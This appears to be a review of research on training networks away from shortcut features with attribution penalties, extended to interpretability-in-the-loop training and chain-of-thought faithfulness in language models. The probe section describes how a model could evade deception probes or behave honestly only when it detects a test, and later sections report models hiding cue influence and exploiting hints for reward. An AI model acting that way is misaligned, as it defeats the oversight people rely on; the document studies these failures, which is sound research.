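The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs. The decoy digits are a harder version of Decoy MNIST. Half of each image, on a random side, is filled by a decoy that reveals the label. The leaf images come from a laboratory, and the network has to recognise diseased leaves without using the background. About half of the benign skin lesions have a coloured patch beside them.

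| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| Noise in the mask | 19.5 ± 1.4 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| Attack in the mask | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 ± 2.0 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
| Attack and gradient penalty | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
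| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

Combining methods helped most on the decoy digits, and the gradients suggest why. After training with the 2017 penalty, the median size of the masked gradient was only 0.0023, but the median ratio of masked to core gradient was 0.26, so the penalty had also suppressed the core features. With interval bounds, the ratio was only 0.05, but the masked gradient was 6.7. Each method therefore corrected a fault of the other. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the validation images had reassigned decoys.

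Heo and colleagues also explain that adding noise works poorly when many inputs are irrelevant because the model averages those inputs, which cancels their noise. Suppose D shortcuts all equal the label, while the core feature equals the label plus random error with variance 1/K. If training adds noise with variance 1 to every shortcut, the best linear model gives each shortcut a weight of 1/(D + K) and the core feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10, the core feature has 91% of the total weight when there is one shortcut and 1% when there are 1,000.

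The proof covers only noise, but they treat the weakness it identifies as one of perturbation methods in general. A worst-case change moves all the shortcuts in the same direction, so averaging the shortcuts doesn't cancel it. In practice, an attack may not find this change in a deep network, and interval bounds may be too loose.

Combining the attack with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign skin lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. Answering "benign" more often would produce the same pattern, so these figures alone do not prove that the network relied less on the patch.

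A more direct test covered the patch with the image's average colour. In networks trained with the attack, this lowered accuracy on benign lesions that originally had a patch from 99.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 81.6% with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with interval bounds and the gradient penalty. All three therefore probably still depended on the patch. The standard deviations with the patch covered were between 9.5 and 17 points, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain, and the test has no figure for an ordinary network.

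### Bounding the gradient over a region

Ghitu and colleagues return to the gradient but penalise its largest value near each example. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons", and state its loss as

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖₂, where ‖ξ‖ ≤ e.

The benefit follows from the mean value theorem. For a smooth f and a mask of zeros and ones, some point on the straight line between x and x + m ⊙ ξ satisfies

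f(x + m ⊙ ξ) − f(x) = ∇f(that point) · (m ⊙ ξ).

If the masked gradient has size at most d everywhere in the region, the right-hand side is at most d × e. For example, if d = 0.1 and e = 2, no permitted change to the shortcut moves the output by more than 0.2. Networks that use max(0, z) have corners, but adding up the gradient along the line gives the same limit.

The paper instead uses a Taylor expansion to derive the limit de(1 + ½e). Its proof includes the false claim that a limit on the gradient also limits the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For example, the function 0.01 sin(1000xₛ) has a slope that never exceeds 10, but its second derivative reaches 10,000. The stated limit still holds because it is larger than de.

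The error affects the comparison with Heo and colleagues. Ghitu and colleagues argue that methods that bound the output leave out the extra term ½de², but the direct proof has no such term, and a bound on the output already covers changes of every order.

They also argue from linear regression that bounding the output becomes less effective as the number k of irrelevant inputs grows. If the output can change by at most τ, they bound the size of the irrelevant weights by √k τ/e. But they get the factor √k by changing one input at a time. Changing all the inputs together gives a bound of τ/e for any k.

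### Three approximations, and what they compute

The maximum in the loss is again too hard to find exactly, so R4 has three versions:

- The sampled version tries random changes inside the mask and keeps the largest result.
- The attack version searches for a large result by projected gradient descent.
- The certified version uses gradient intervals to compute an upper limit. The interval arithmetic takes at most four times as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

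However, the formulas for these versions do not compute the quantity in the stated loss. They compute

‖∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) − ∇f(x)‖,

which is the change in the gradient, not its size. Like the width of a gradient interval, this quantity can be zero even when dependence is strong. In the two-input example, it is zero for every linear model and gives no reason to prefer (2, 0). The paper's claim that a small certified value keeps the prediction from changing fails for the same reason.

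Adding the 2017 penalty would fix this, because the size of the gradient at any point in the region is at most its size at x plus the size of its change from x. The paper describes R4 as reducing both the gradient at x and the change, but the printed loss has no separate term for the gradient at x. The experiments are therefore evidence about the programs that Ghitu and colleagues ran, which may not match the printed loss, with or without the 2017 penalty.

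Randomly changing the numbers that represent a word usually doesn't produce another word, so for text the sampled version replaces irrelevant words with others from a list. The attack version, as described, goes through the irrelevant words in order and chooses the replacement that gives the largest gradient, rather than the largest change in gradient.

### Worst-group accuracy with R4

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over runs. Decoy MNIST follows the 2017 design, with a small patch in one corner, so its figures cannot be compared with those for the decoy digits above. Decoy DERM puts a similar coloured patch on images of skin lesions. In the film reviews, every positive training review begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contains one of the two words at random.

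| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Skin lesions | Leaves | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 | – |
| R4, sampled | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
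| R4, attack | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |
| R4, certified | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 | – |

Certified R4 has a clear lead only on Decoy MNIST. On skin lesions, it leads the combined method of Heo and colleagues by 0.6 points, far less than its standard deviation of 9.2. The sampled version did best on the lesions, but its results on leaves varied by 29 points.

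The baseline, the 2017 penalty, may also be weak. It averaged 92.2% accuracy on Decoy MNIST, but Friedrich and colleagues reached 98.8% with the same penalty in their own setup, which is higher than certified R4's 97.0%.

Ghitu and colleagues report no certified results for the tests with the largest networks, which used BERT on the film reviews and ResNet-18 on Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks for core and irrelevant regions. On Salient ImageNet, relative core sensitivity was 0.48 with ordinary training, 0.52 with the 2017 penalty and 0.69 with the attack version of R4. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 99.1% with both ordinary training and the attack version. They report no standard deviations for this test.

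The widths of the gradient intervals roughly indicate how selective the certified method is. On Decoy MNIST, the average width was 0.93 inside the mask and 39.4 outside it. On skin lesions, it was 0.90 inside and 1.07 outside, so the network was hardly more stable on the patches than on the lesions. The method trains on the same intervals, which gives it an advantage on this measure.

### Masks and weight decay

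Ghitu and colleagues also reduced the share of training examples with masks. In their main comparison on Decoy MNIST, the 2017 penalty and the interval method of Heo and colleagues deteriorated quickly as masks became rarer, while certified R4 kept its accuracy until no masks were left. But they also reduced weight decay in proportion to the masks, so the decline of the older methods can't be attributed to the missing masks alone.

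With weight decay fixed, the accuracy of every method except certified R4 hardly varied with the number of masks, but it fell quickly when the weight decay changed. On this dataset, much of the improvement therefore came from weight decay rather than from the masks, which fits the argument of Heo and colleagues that gradient penalties need a smooth network. Certified R4 used no weight decay, and adding some made little difference. Its accuracy collapsed without masks, so it is the only one of these methods for which the test clearly shows that the masks mattered.

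Enlarged masks harmed R4 the most because they also covered core features. Slightly shifted masks were harmful too, but masks that were too small did little harm. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that a few accurate masks are better than many poor ones.

Certified R4 was also sensitive to the size of the network. Its accuracy fell rapidly when layers were added or removed without retuning the training. The gradient intervals inside the masks stayed narrow even then, so a network can meet a strict limit on its use of the shortcut and still fail to learn the task.

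## Whether the training changes behaviour or only the explanation, 2019 to 2026

A network can satisfy a penalty on its attributions without giving up the target feature, because training may change the attributions more than it changes what the network uses. This is easiest to see with penalties that first rescale the attributions so that they sum to 1. In the two-input example, let x₁ be 1 or −1. The (1, 1) model has a gradient of 1 on each input, so the core feature x₁ receives 50% of the total. Now add a small ripple:

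f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000πx₁).

The ripple is zero at both values of x₁ in the data and never exceeds 0.01 in size, but its slope at those values is 10π, or about 31.4. The gradient on x₁ becomes 32.4, or 97% of the total. The gradient on the shortcut x₂ is still 1, and the output is still 0 when x₂ = −x₁.

The 2017 penalty doesn't rescale the gradients, so the ripple would not reduce the penalty. But a network could satisfy it by keeping its output flat around each training example and changing it between examples. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite studies from 2019 and 2020 in which researchers altered attributions while leaving predictions nearly unchanged.

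Plausibility is how well an attribution matches what a person thinks should matter, and fidelity is how well it matches what changes the model's output. The ripple makes the gradient more plausible but less faithful.

### Attributions and accuracy on X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether networks with better-placed attributions also do better when a shortcut fails. They compared ordinary training with five ways of using masks:

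- Masked training uses only images in which the pixels outside the core region are shuffled.
- ActDiff shows the network the whole image and penalises the distance ‖h(x) − h(x shuffled)‖₂ between its activations for the original and the shuffled version.
- An adversary tries to tell from the activations whether the image was shuffled.
- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the core region.
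- The 2017 penalty covers the same area.

The measure of plausibility was the overlap between the core region and an equal number of the highest-scoring pixels. This overlap is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. If each area has 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

The network had to tell whether an artificial image contained one cross or two. In training, a small box revealed the answer by which bottom corner it was in, and the corners were swapped in the test. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0, meaning that the network ranked every pair of test images from opposite classes in the wrong order. Here, networks with better overlap also had a higher AUC.

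The relation disappeared on real X-rays. In one task, the network detected an enlarged heart, and 90% of the training images with the condition came from one collection and the rest from another. The core region was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the other task, the network detected pneumonia, and 90% of the X-rays with the disease were taken from one direction and the rest from another. Boxes marked the signs of disease. Both correlations were reversed in the test images. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the overlap calculated from Integrated Gradients.

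| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversary | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the best AUC and the worst overlap. In the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but masked training gave a higher AUC with much less overlap. Across all the individual runs, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relation between AUC and overlap in either task, and they came to doubt that attribution maps can reveal whether a network relies on a shortcut.

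Attributions in the right place don't prove that a network ignores a shortcut, because the shortcut can lie inside the core region. The direction of the X-ray changes how the lungs themselves look, so a network could use the direction even if all its attribution fell on the lungs. Attribution to a shortcut is not conclusive evidence that the network relies on it, either. On the artificial images, the masked training data never contained an intact box and the network did well in the test, but its attribution maps still highlighted the box.

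The pneumonia figures are weak evidence about plausibility because every overlap is below 0.1, which leaves little room for differences. They do show changes in behaviour. GradMask raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.49. That is no better than guessing, but it means the network no longer ranked patients mainly by the direction of the X-ray. Viviano and colleagues warn that they tested only small datasets with large shifts. ActDiff lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.60 when direction and disease were unrelated, so its benefit depended on there being a shortcut to remove.

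### When plausibility goes with accuracy

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) offer an explanation for such weak relations. They studied networks that answer questions about images. Each network receives the image as a set of vectors, one for each detected object. Annotations mark the objects that matter for the question.

They added four terms to the loss. Below, x_core is the input with only the important objects, x_rest is the input with only the other objects, a is the attribution and e is the annotation.

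- Sufficiency adds the loss on the reduced input, ℓ(f(x_core), y), so the network has to find the answer from the important objects alone.
- Uncertainty penalises the distance between f(x_rest) and equal probabilities for all answers.
- Invariance penalises the attributions on the unimportant objects, ‖a_rest‖₁, after rescaling all attributions to a common size.
- Alignment rewards a high cosine similarity between a and e.

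Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the network's training inputs, while Invariance and Alignment act on its attributions. The table shows results on CLEVR-XAI, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Stability is the share of answers that stay the same when randomly chosen unimportant objects are added to the important ones. Plausibility is the rank correlation between attributions and annotations.

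| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | Accuracy under shift | Stability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 36.8% | 77.9% | 0.29 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9% | 40.9% | 90.8% | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3% | 38.3% | 86.6% | 0.09 |
| Invariance | 71.4% | 38.9% | 76.3% | 0.29 |
| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 79.5% | 0.37 |
| All four | 72.8% | 43.8% | 91.7% | 0.23 |

The Invariance penalty did not make the answers less sensitive to unimportant objects. Stability fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.3%. Sufficiency, which does not use attributions, raised stability to 90.8%. The comparison somewhat favours Sufficiency, because the test hides objects by replacing their vectors with a fixed vector, and Sufficiency training uses inputs altered in the same way.

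The combination of all four had the highest accuracy, but its attributions were less plausible than those from ordinary training. Across the networks trained on this dataset, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was 0.14, with an uncertainty of 0.19.

Ying and colleagues then grouped about four million individual predictions by how faithful their attributions were. An attribution counted as faithful if keeping only the highest-scoring objects left the network's confidence in its answer nearly unchanged, or if removing those objects lowered it. Among the most faithful attributions, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest plausibility to about 90% at the highest. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy.

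If an attribution highlights the features a person would use, this shows that the network used them only if the attribution is accurate. The data fit this account but don't prove that making attributions more plausible improves the answers, because a simple scene, for example, could make the question easier to answer and the attribution more accurate.

Earlier work had found that some methods of this kind improved accuracy even with random annotations, so random annotations are a useful control. With all four additions, they reduced accuracy under shift to 33.3%, lower than with ordinary training. The improvement to 43.8% therefore came from the content of the annotations.

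However, the shift in this experiment changes how often each type of question occurs, rather than the link between the answer and the unimportant objects, so accuracy under shift measures dependence on those objects only indirectly. A network's accuracy on familiar questions had a correlation of 0.86 with its accuracy under shift, and adding stability and two similar measures to the prediction did not improve it (0.85). Ying and colleagues no longer recommend such measures for predicting performance under shift. But the measures could still be informative about a shortcut in the image, because this shift does not change such shortcuts.

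### The same four objectives against known shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues applied the four objectives to their clothing images, with the patch, background or tint as the shortcut, at all three strengths of correlation. The mask is the outline of the clothing. Using 20,000 images per version, they trained a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) from scratch and a vision transformer that had already been trained on ImageNet.

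For each objective, they tried five strengths between 0.05 and 1, with five training runs for each. They also tested all four objectives together, each at the strength that had worked best on its own. The figures below are for the ResNet-18. The transformer depended less on the shortcuts to begin with, so there was less to improve, but its accuracy and plausibility results followed the same overall pattern.

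Sufficiency raised average accuracy on images with a random shortcut by up to 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 for Invariance and Alignment. The gains were largest where the shortcut was strongest, and accuracy on images without a shortcut did not improve notably. Accuracy on images with the shortcut intact often fell, as expected.

The results on partial images were consistent with this. After Sufficiency training, networks recognised more clothing without the shortcut and were less accurate on the shortcut alone, most clearly for patches and strong background shortcuts. Uncertainty training sometimes reduced accuracy on the shortcut alone, but it often reduced accuracy on the clothing alone as well. A network can also satisfy the Uncertainty objective by following the patch only when clothing is present, because the objective does not penalise the patch's effect on a complete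 image.

The two-input example shows why Sufficiency works when a mask can isolate the shortcut. The reduced input is (x₁, 0), so the training loss is

m(2 − w₁ − w₂)² + λm(2 − w₁)²,

where m is the average of x₁². Only the weights (2, 0) make both terms zero. The objective is similar to the altered examples of CAIPI, except that the feature always takes a neutral value instead of random ones.

### Plausibility without better behaviour

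Invariance and Alignment were much better at changing the attributions. They raised plausibility by up to 14 points on average. The measure was Importance Mass, the share of all attribution that lies on the clothing:

IM = Σ |aᵢ| over the clothing / Σ |aᵢ| over the whole image.

This improvement partly follows from how the test is defined. When the attributions sum to 1, the Invariance penalty equals 1 − IM, so training optimises almost exactly the quantity that the plausibility score measures. The main differences are that the test uses new images and explains the predicted class, while training explains the correct class.

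Other attribution methods give a more independent check. The networks were trained on input gradients, but plausibility also rose for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 64 noisy copies of an image. It rose less, and less consistently, for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter larger parts of the input.

A tiny ripple cannot explain the improvement in Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's noise would average the ripple out, and the ripple's slopes would add up to zero along the line that Integrated Gradients uses. But attributions can also shift towards a core feature on a larger scale without the model depending less on the shortcut. In the two-input example, the model with weights (3, −1) fits the training data as well as (1, 1) and has an equally large error in use, but the core feature's share of the attribution is 75% instead of 50%. Invariance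 and Alignment depend only on relative sizes, so increasing the gradient on the clothing satisfies them just as well as reducing the gradient on the shortcut.

### Fidelity as a separate matter

To measure fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels step by step in two orders, starting either with the highest-scoring or with the lowest-scoring ones. With a faithful attribution, the predicted class should change early in the first case and late in the second. Their score is

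DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³,

where n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the original prediction survives i steps of removing the highest-scoring pixels, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same for the lowest-scoring pixels. The cubed factor gives early steps more weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02.

Fidelity did not rise and fall with accuracy or plausibility. Invariance and Alignment increased it for some gradient-based attributions, but less reliably than they increased plausibility. Sufficiency often reduced it. With a background shortcut at 0.95, Sufficiency improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods.

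A network that relies on the patch scores high on fidelity if the attribution also points to the patch, so a high score doesn't mean that the network uses the right evidence. With the patch at 0.95, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but lowered fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the attributions towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's behaviour.

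That account is less convincing for Sufficiency, which doesn't train the attributions. Sufficiency may also score lower because it fills the background with the average colour, and the fidelity test replaces pixels with nearly the same value. The network may then keep its prediction for longer even when the test removes important pixels, which lowers the score. But a version of the test that instead adds noise led to similar conclusions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

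### Why the tint was harder to remove

None of the objectives worked as well against the tint. Removing the background from an image removes the patch in the corner but leaves the tint on the clothing, which still predicts the label. In the two-input example, the reduced input is then (x₁, x₂) instead of (x₁, 0). Both terms of the loss are zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2, so Sufficiency does not favour (2, 0).

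A penalty on attributions outside the clothing has the same weakness. It discourages the network from using the tint in the background, but the network can still use the tint in the clothing without penalty. If it did, its attributions would lie entirely on the clothing, and every plausibility score based on the outline would be perfect. Invariance and Alignment came closer to Sufficiency on the tint mainly because Sufficiency lost its advantage.

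This result is stronger evidence about the masks than about the objectives. Recolouring the training images at random would directly break the link between tint and label, but someone would have to know that the tint is the shortcut.

### How much the comparison settles

The images are small and synthetic, the masks are exact, and a program inserted every shortcut, so the results may not carry over to shortcuts that arise naturally. The main results also use the penalty strength with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, which makes each method look better than it is, although an appendix describes tuning on a validation set. If chance moved each of the five medians by about one point, the best of them would be about 1.2 points too high on average. A gain of 1.6 points could therefore be largely due to this selection, but a gain of 4.8 points is harder to explain that way. The ranking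 of the objectives is more reliable than the size of the gains, because the same selection favoured all of them.

The weak result for Alignment also conflicts with the tests by Ying and colleagues, where Alignment gave the largest gain of any single objective, 4.8 points. They chose their settings without using shifted data, so how they chose them doesn't explain the difference. The experiments used different kinds of shift and different inputs, whole objects in one case and pixels in the other. An attribution for a whole object may be closer to what the network uses than one for a pixel.

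Some penalties on gradients have changed behaviour. The 2017 penalty restored accuracy on Decoy MNIST, and R4 improved worst-group accuracy on several datasets. Both act on the actual size of gradients instead of their share of the total. Dembinsky and colleagues tested only rescaled attributions, so the comparison does not rule out such effects. Their results are still the strongest reason not to accept a better attribution map as proof that a gradient penalty has worked.

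### Training against interpretability tools

A similar dispute is about whether tools that read a language model's internal activations remain informative after the model is trained against them. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether, for example, a statement by the model is false. Researchers can use a probe to inspect a finished model, or they can add its score to the training loss.

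Suppose a probe detects deception from a single activation. Training that penalises the probe's score could move the information to another activation, where later layers still use it. The probe would then no longer detect deception, although the model's behaviour had not changed. Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries had a similar weakness. They scored no better than chance, but a new classifier could still recover the property they were trained to predict.

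People can check whether training reduced a network's dependence on an image patch by changing the patch and measuring the output. There is no equally simple test for deception, because a model that deceives well may behave honestly whenever it detects signs of a test. Losing a working probe is therefore more serious for deception than for an image patch.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known objections to training models on interpretability tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools to detect when a model is misbehaving. Byrnes agrees with both about the straightforward use of this training on language models, unless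 the tools become so good that nothing can escape them, which he considers unlikely.

Byrnes makes an exception for systems in which the training signal does not directly change the part that the tool reads. His example is the human brain, which in his account stores beliefs and desires separately. A belief that a friend is suffering can trigger an innate reaction that changes what a person wants, but the reaction doesn't directly change the belief, so there is no direct pressure to hide the belief from whatever detects it. Byrnes later added that if such a system happens to deceive in a way that the detector misses, the reward can still teach it to do so again.

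*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes a practical method with a similar separation. It concedes that simply training against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. To reduce false statements, Goodfire instead runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model and uses the score as a reward. Training can change the copy's activations only by changing the text the copy reads, so the model can't raise its reward just by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write false statements that the probe misses.

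Goodfire reports that this worked over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements from the trained model's own activations. This is the most relevant evidence in the debate, but Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, and the essay defers the detailed results to forthcoming work.

Goodfire also proposes using fast tools to guide training and keeping slower, more thorough ones to test the finished model. The experiments on clothing images suggest that the two sets of tools should not be closely related. Training on input gradients also made closely related attributions more plausible, so those attributions would have been a poor independent test. Goodfire acknowledges that many tools share assumptions about how networks represent information, which limits how independent they can be.

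Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research on these methods without claiming that developers should use them on their most capable models. All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what people want, he argues, and whether internal measures are worse than others is a question for experiments. He sees several differences that could matter:

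- The method is more likely to work when the model has another good way to perform the task. The penalty then only has to make the unwanted solution less attractive than the alternative. If the task requires the unwanted behaviour, training will search for a way around the penalty.
- A frozen probe worries him less than one that researchers keep retraining. After training against a frozen probe, a new one can probably still find the information. Repeated retraining could leave a model that no probe can read.
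- The purpose matters. Training a model to write tidier code probably does less damage to safety checks than training it not to deceive.

The second of these conditions involves a trade-off, because Nanda expects retraining the probe to make the method more effective. A frozen probe is easier for the network to evade, but a retrained one puts more pressure on every tool of the same kind.

Critics who replied to Nanda stress the need for a detector that has not been used in training. They argue that if a model stops showing bad behaviour after training on its internal activations, the obvious possibility is that the behaviour is now hidden. They think a method should be shown not to cause concealment before companies use it, but they expect companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it does. Nanda answers that interpretability includes many tools that can fail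 separately, so a nonlinear probe might still work where a linear one fails. He adds that nobody has yet established that these tools are reliable enough to serve as a final test.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes requiring companies that use the method anyway to run their safety evaluations on the version of the model from before this training, and to make that version as widely available as the new one. This keeps one version that the tools have not influenced, but evaluating it can't reveal problems that arise only in the later training.

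## Language models and irrelevant cues in the prompt, 2023 to 2026

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token at a time. The target feature is now often a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, a suggested answer, or a name that signals an applicant's race or gender. Researchers can usually add or delete such a cue without changing the question, so they can measure the model's dependence on it without a mask or a gradient.

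Language models also offer a different kind of explanation. Many write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and people read it to find out what the answer depends on. Training can change this reasoning directly because it is part of the model's output, unlike an attribution, which a fixed formula computes from the network. Papers on this subject use "faithfulness" for what earlier sections call fidelity.

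### Running the question with and without the cue

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it. In one test, the prompt began with example questions whose right answer was always (A). Models then wrote reasoning that justified (A) for a new question without mentioning the pattern, as Chua, Rees and colleagues recount in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024).

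Later tests follow the same plan, which Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out in four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question with a cue that points to a wrong option.
3. If the answer changes to that option, the researcher counts the cue as having influenced it.
4. For these cases only, a program or another model checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

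This gives two figures:

influence rate = answers that changed to the cued option / all answers given with a cue,

mention rate = influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all influenced answers.

Some answers change by chance. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong option 10% of the time, with or without the cue. In two independent runs, it will switch to that option on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of questions, although the cue has no effect. The reasoning has no influence to report in these cases, but the test counts its silence as unfaithful. Young reduces the problem by turning off random sampling. Chua and colleagues avoid it when measuring dependence by subtracting one rate from the other:

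biased reasoning rate = share choosing the cued option with the cue − share choosing it without.

In the example, this is 10% − 10% = 0. But the subtraction doesn't show which answers the cue changed, so checking the reasoning still requires counting individual switches.

### How often the reasoning mentions the cue

Researchers at Anthropic (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. According to Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

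Other tests of DeepSeek-R1 gave higher rates. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, and Young found 74.8%. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. Rates from different papers are not comparable, even for a model of the same name.

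Young's own test covers 498 exam questions and 12 reasoning models with published weights, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. It includes no closed models from companies such as Anthropic and Google. The table gives mention rates for five cues, averaged over all influenced answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as dependent on the cue. The alternative procedure first searched for key phrases and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

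| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns differ most for the professor. Reasoning that repeats the professor's opinion and then relies only on the subject matter passes the phrase search, even though a reader couldn't tell from it that the opinion decided the answer. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 by the phrase search (98.9%) and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%).

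As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, mention rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with almost no relation to model size. Unmentioned influence can still be common in a model with a high mention rate if cues change many of its answers. Cues changed 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers and 22.4% of Seed-1.6-Flash's. Multiplying each figure by the share of changed answers that did not mention the cue gives about 14% of all cued questions for both models, although their mention rates are nearly 30 points apart.

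The cue appears much less often in the final answer, which is all that many users see, than in the reasoning text. In a keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer may just not give reasons.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue, so leaving it out is not always a fault. For example, a cue could lead a model to consider an argument for option B and then choose B because of that argument. The reasoning would correctly report the argument but not what prompted it. A reader who wants to know whether the answer would have been different without the cue still needs that missing information.

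### Training on the model's own answers

Chua and colleagues reduce the dependence itself with bias-augmented consistency training:

1. The model answers a question without a cue, and the researchers save its reasoning and answer.
2. They add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. They train the model to produce the saved text when it receives the prompt with the cue.

For a saved response y, the loss is −log P(y | question with cue). The model generated y from the question without the cue, so the average loss is lowest when adding the cue doesn't change the probability of any response. If the model chose A 70% of the time without the cue, it should still choose A 70% of the time when a cue suggests B.

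The method resembles CAIPI, which changes the irrelevant part of an example and keeps the label, but here the label is the model's own answer. Training therefore doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it also preserves the model's mistakes. Choosing the cued option at random matters because if cues always pointed to wrong options, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, which is also a form of dependence on the cue.

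The researchers trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on one kind of cue, many wordings of a user suggesting an answer. They then tested it on new sets of questions with that cue and eight others. They trained a control model on its own responses to clean prompts. The table shows biased reasoning rates in per cent. For the two cues marked with an asterisk, it shows how often the answer changed.

| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
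|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?"* | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model's turn already contains a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An example in the prompt has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square marks the right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcomes of past bets suggest the wrong judgement | 34 | 33 | 25 |
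| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two options* | 51 | 48 | 49 |
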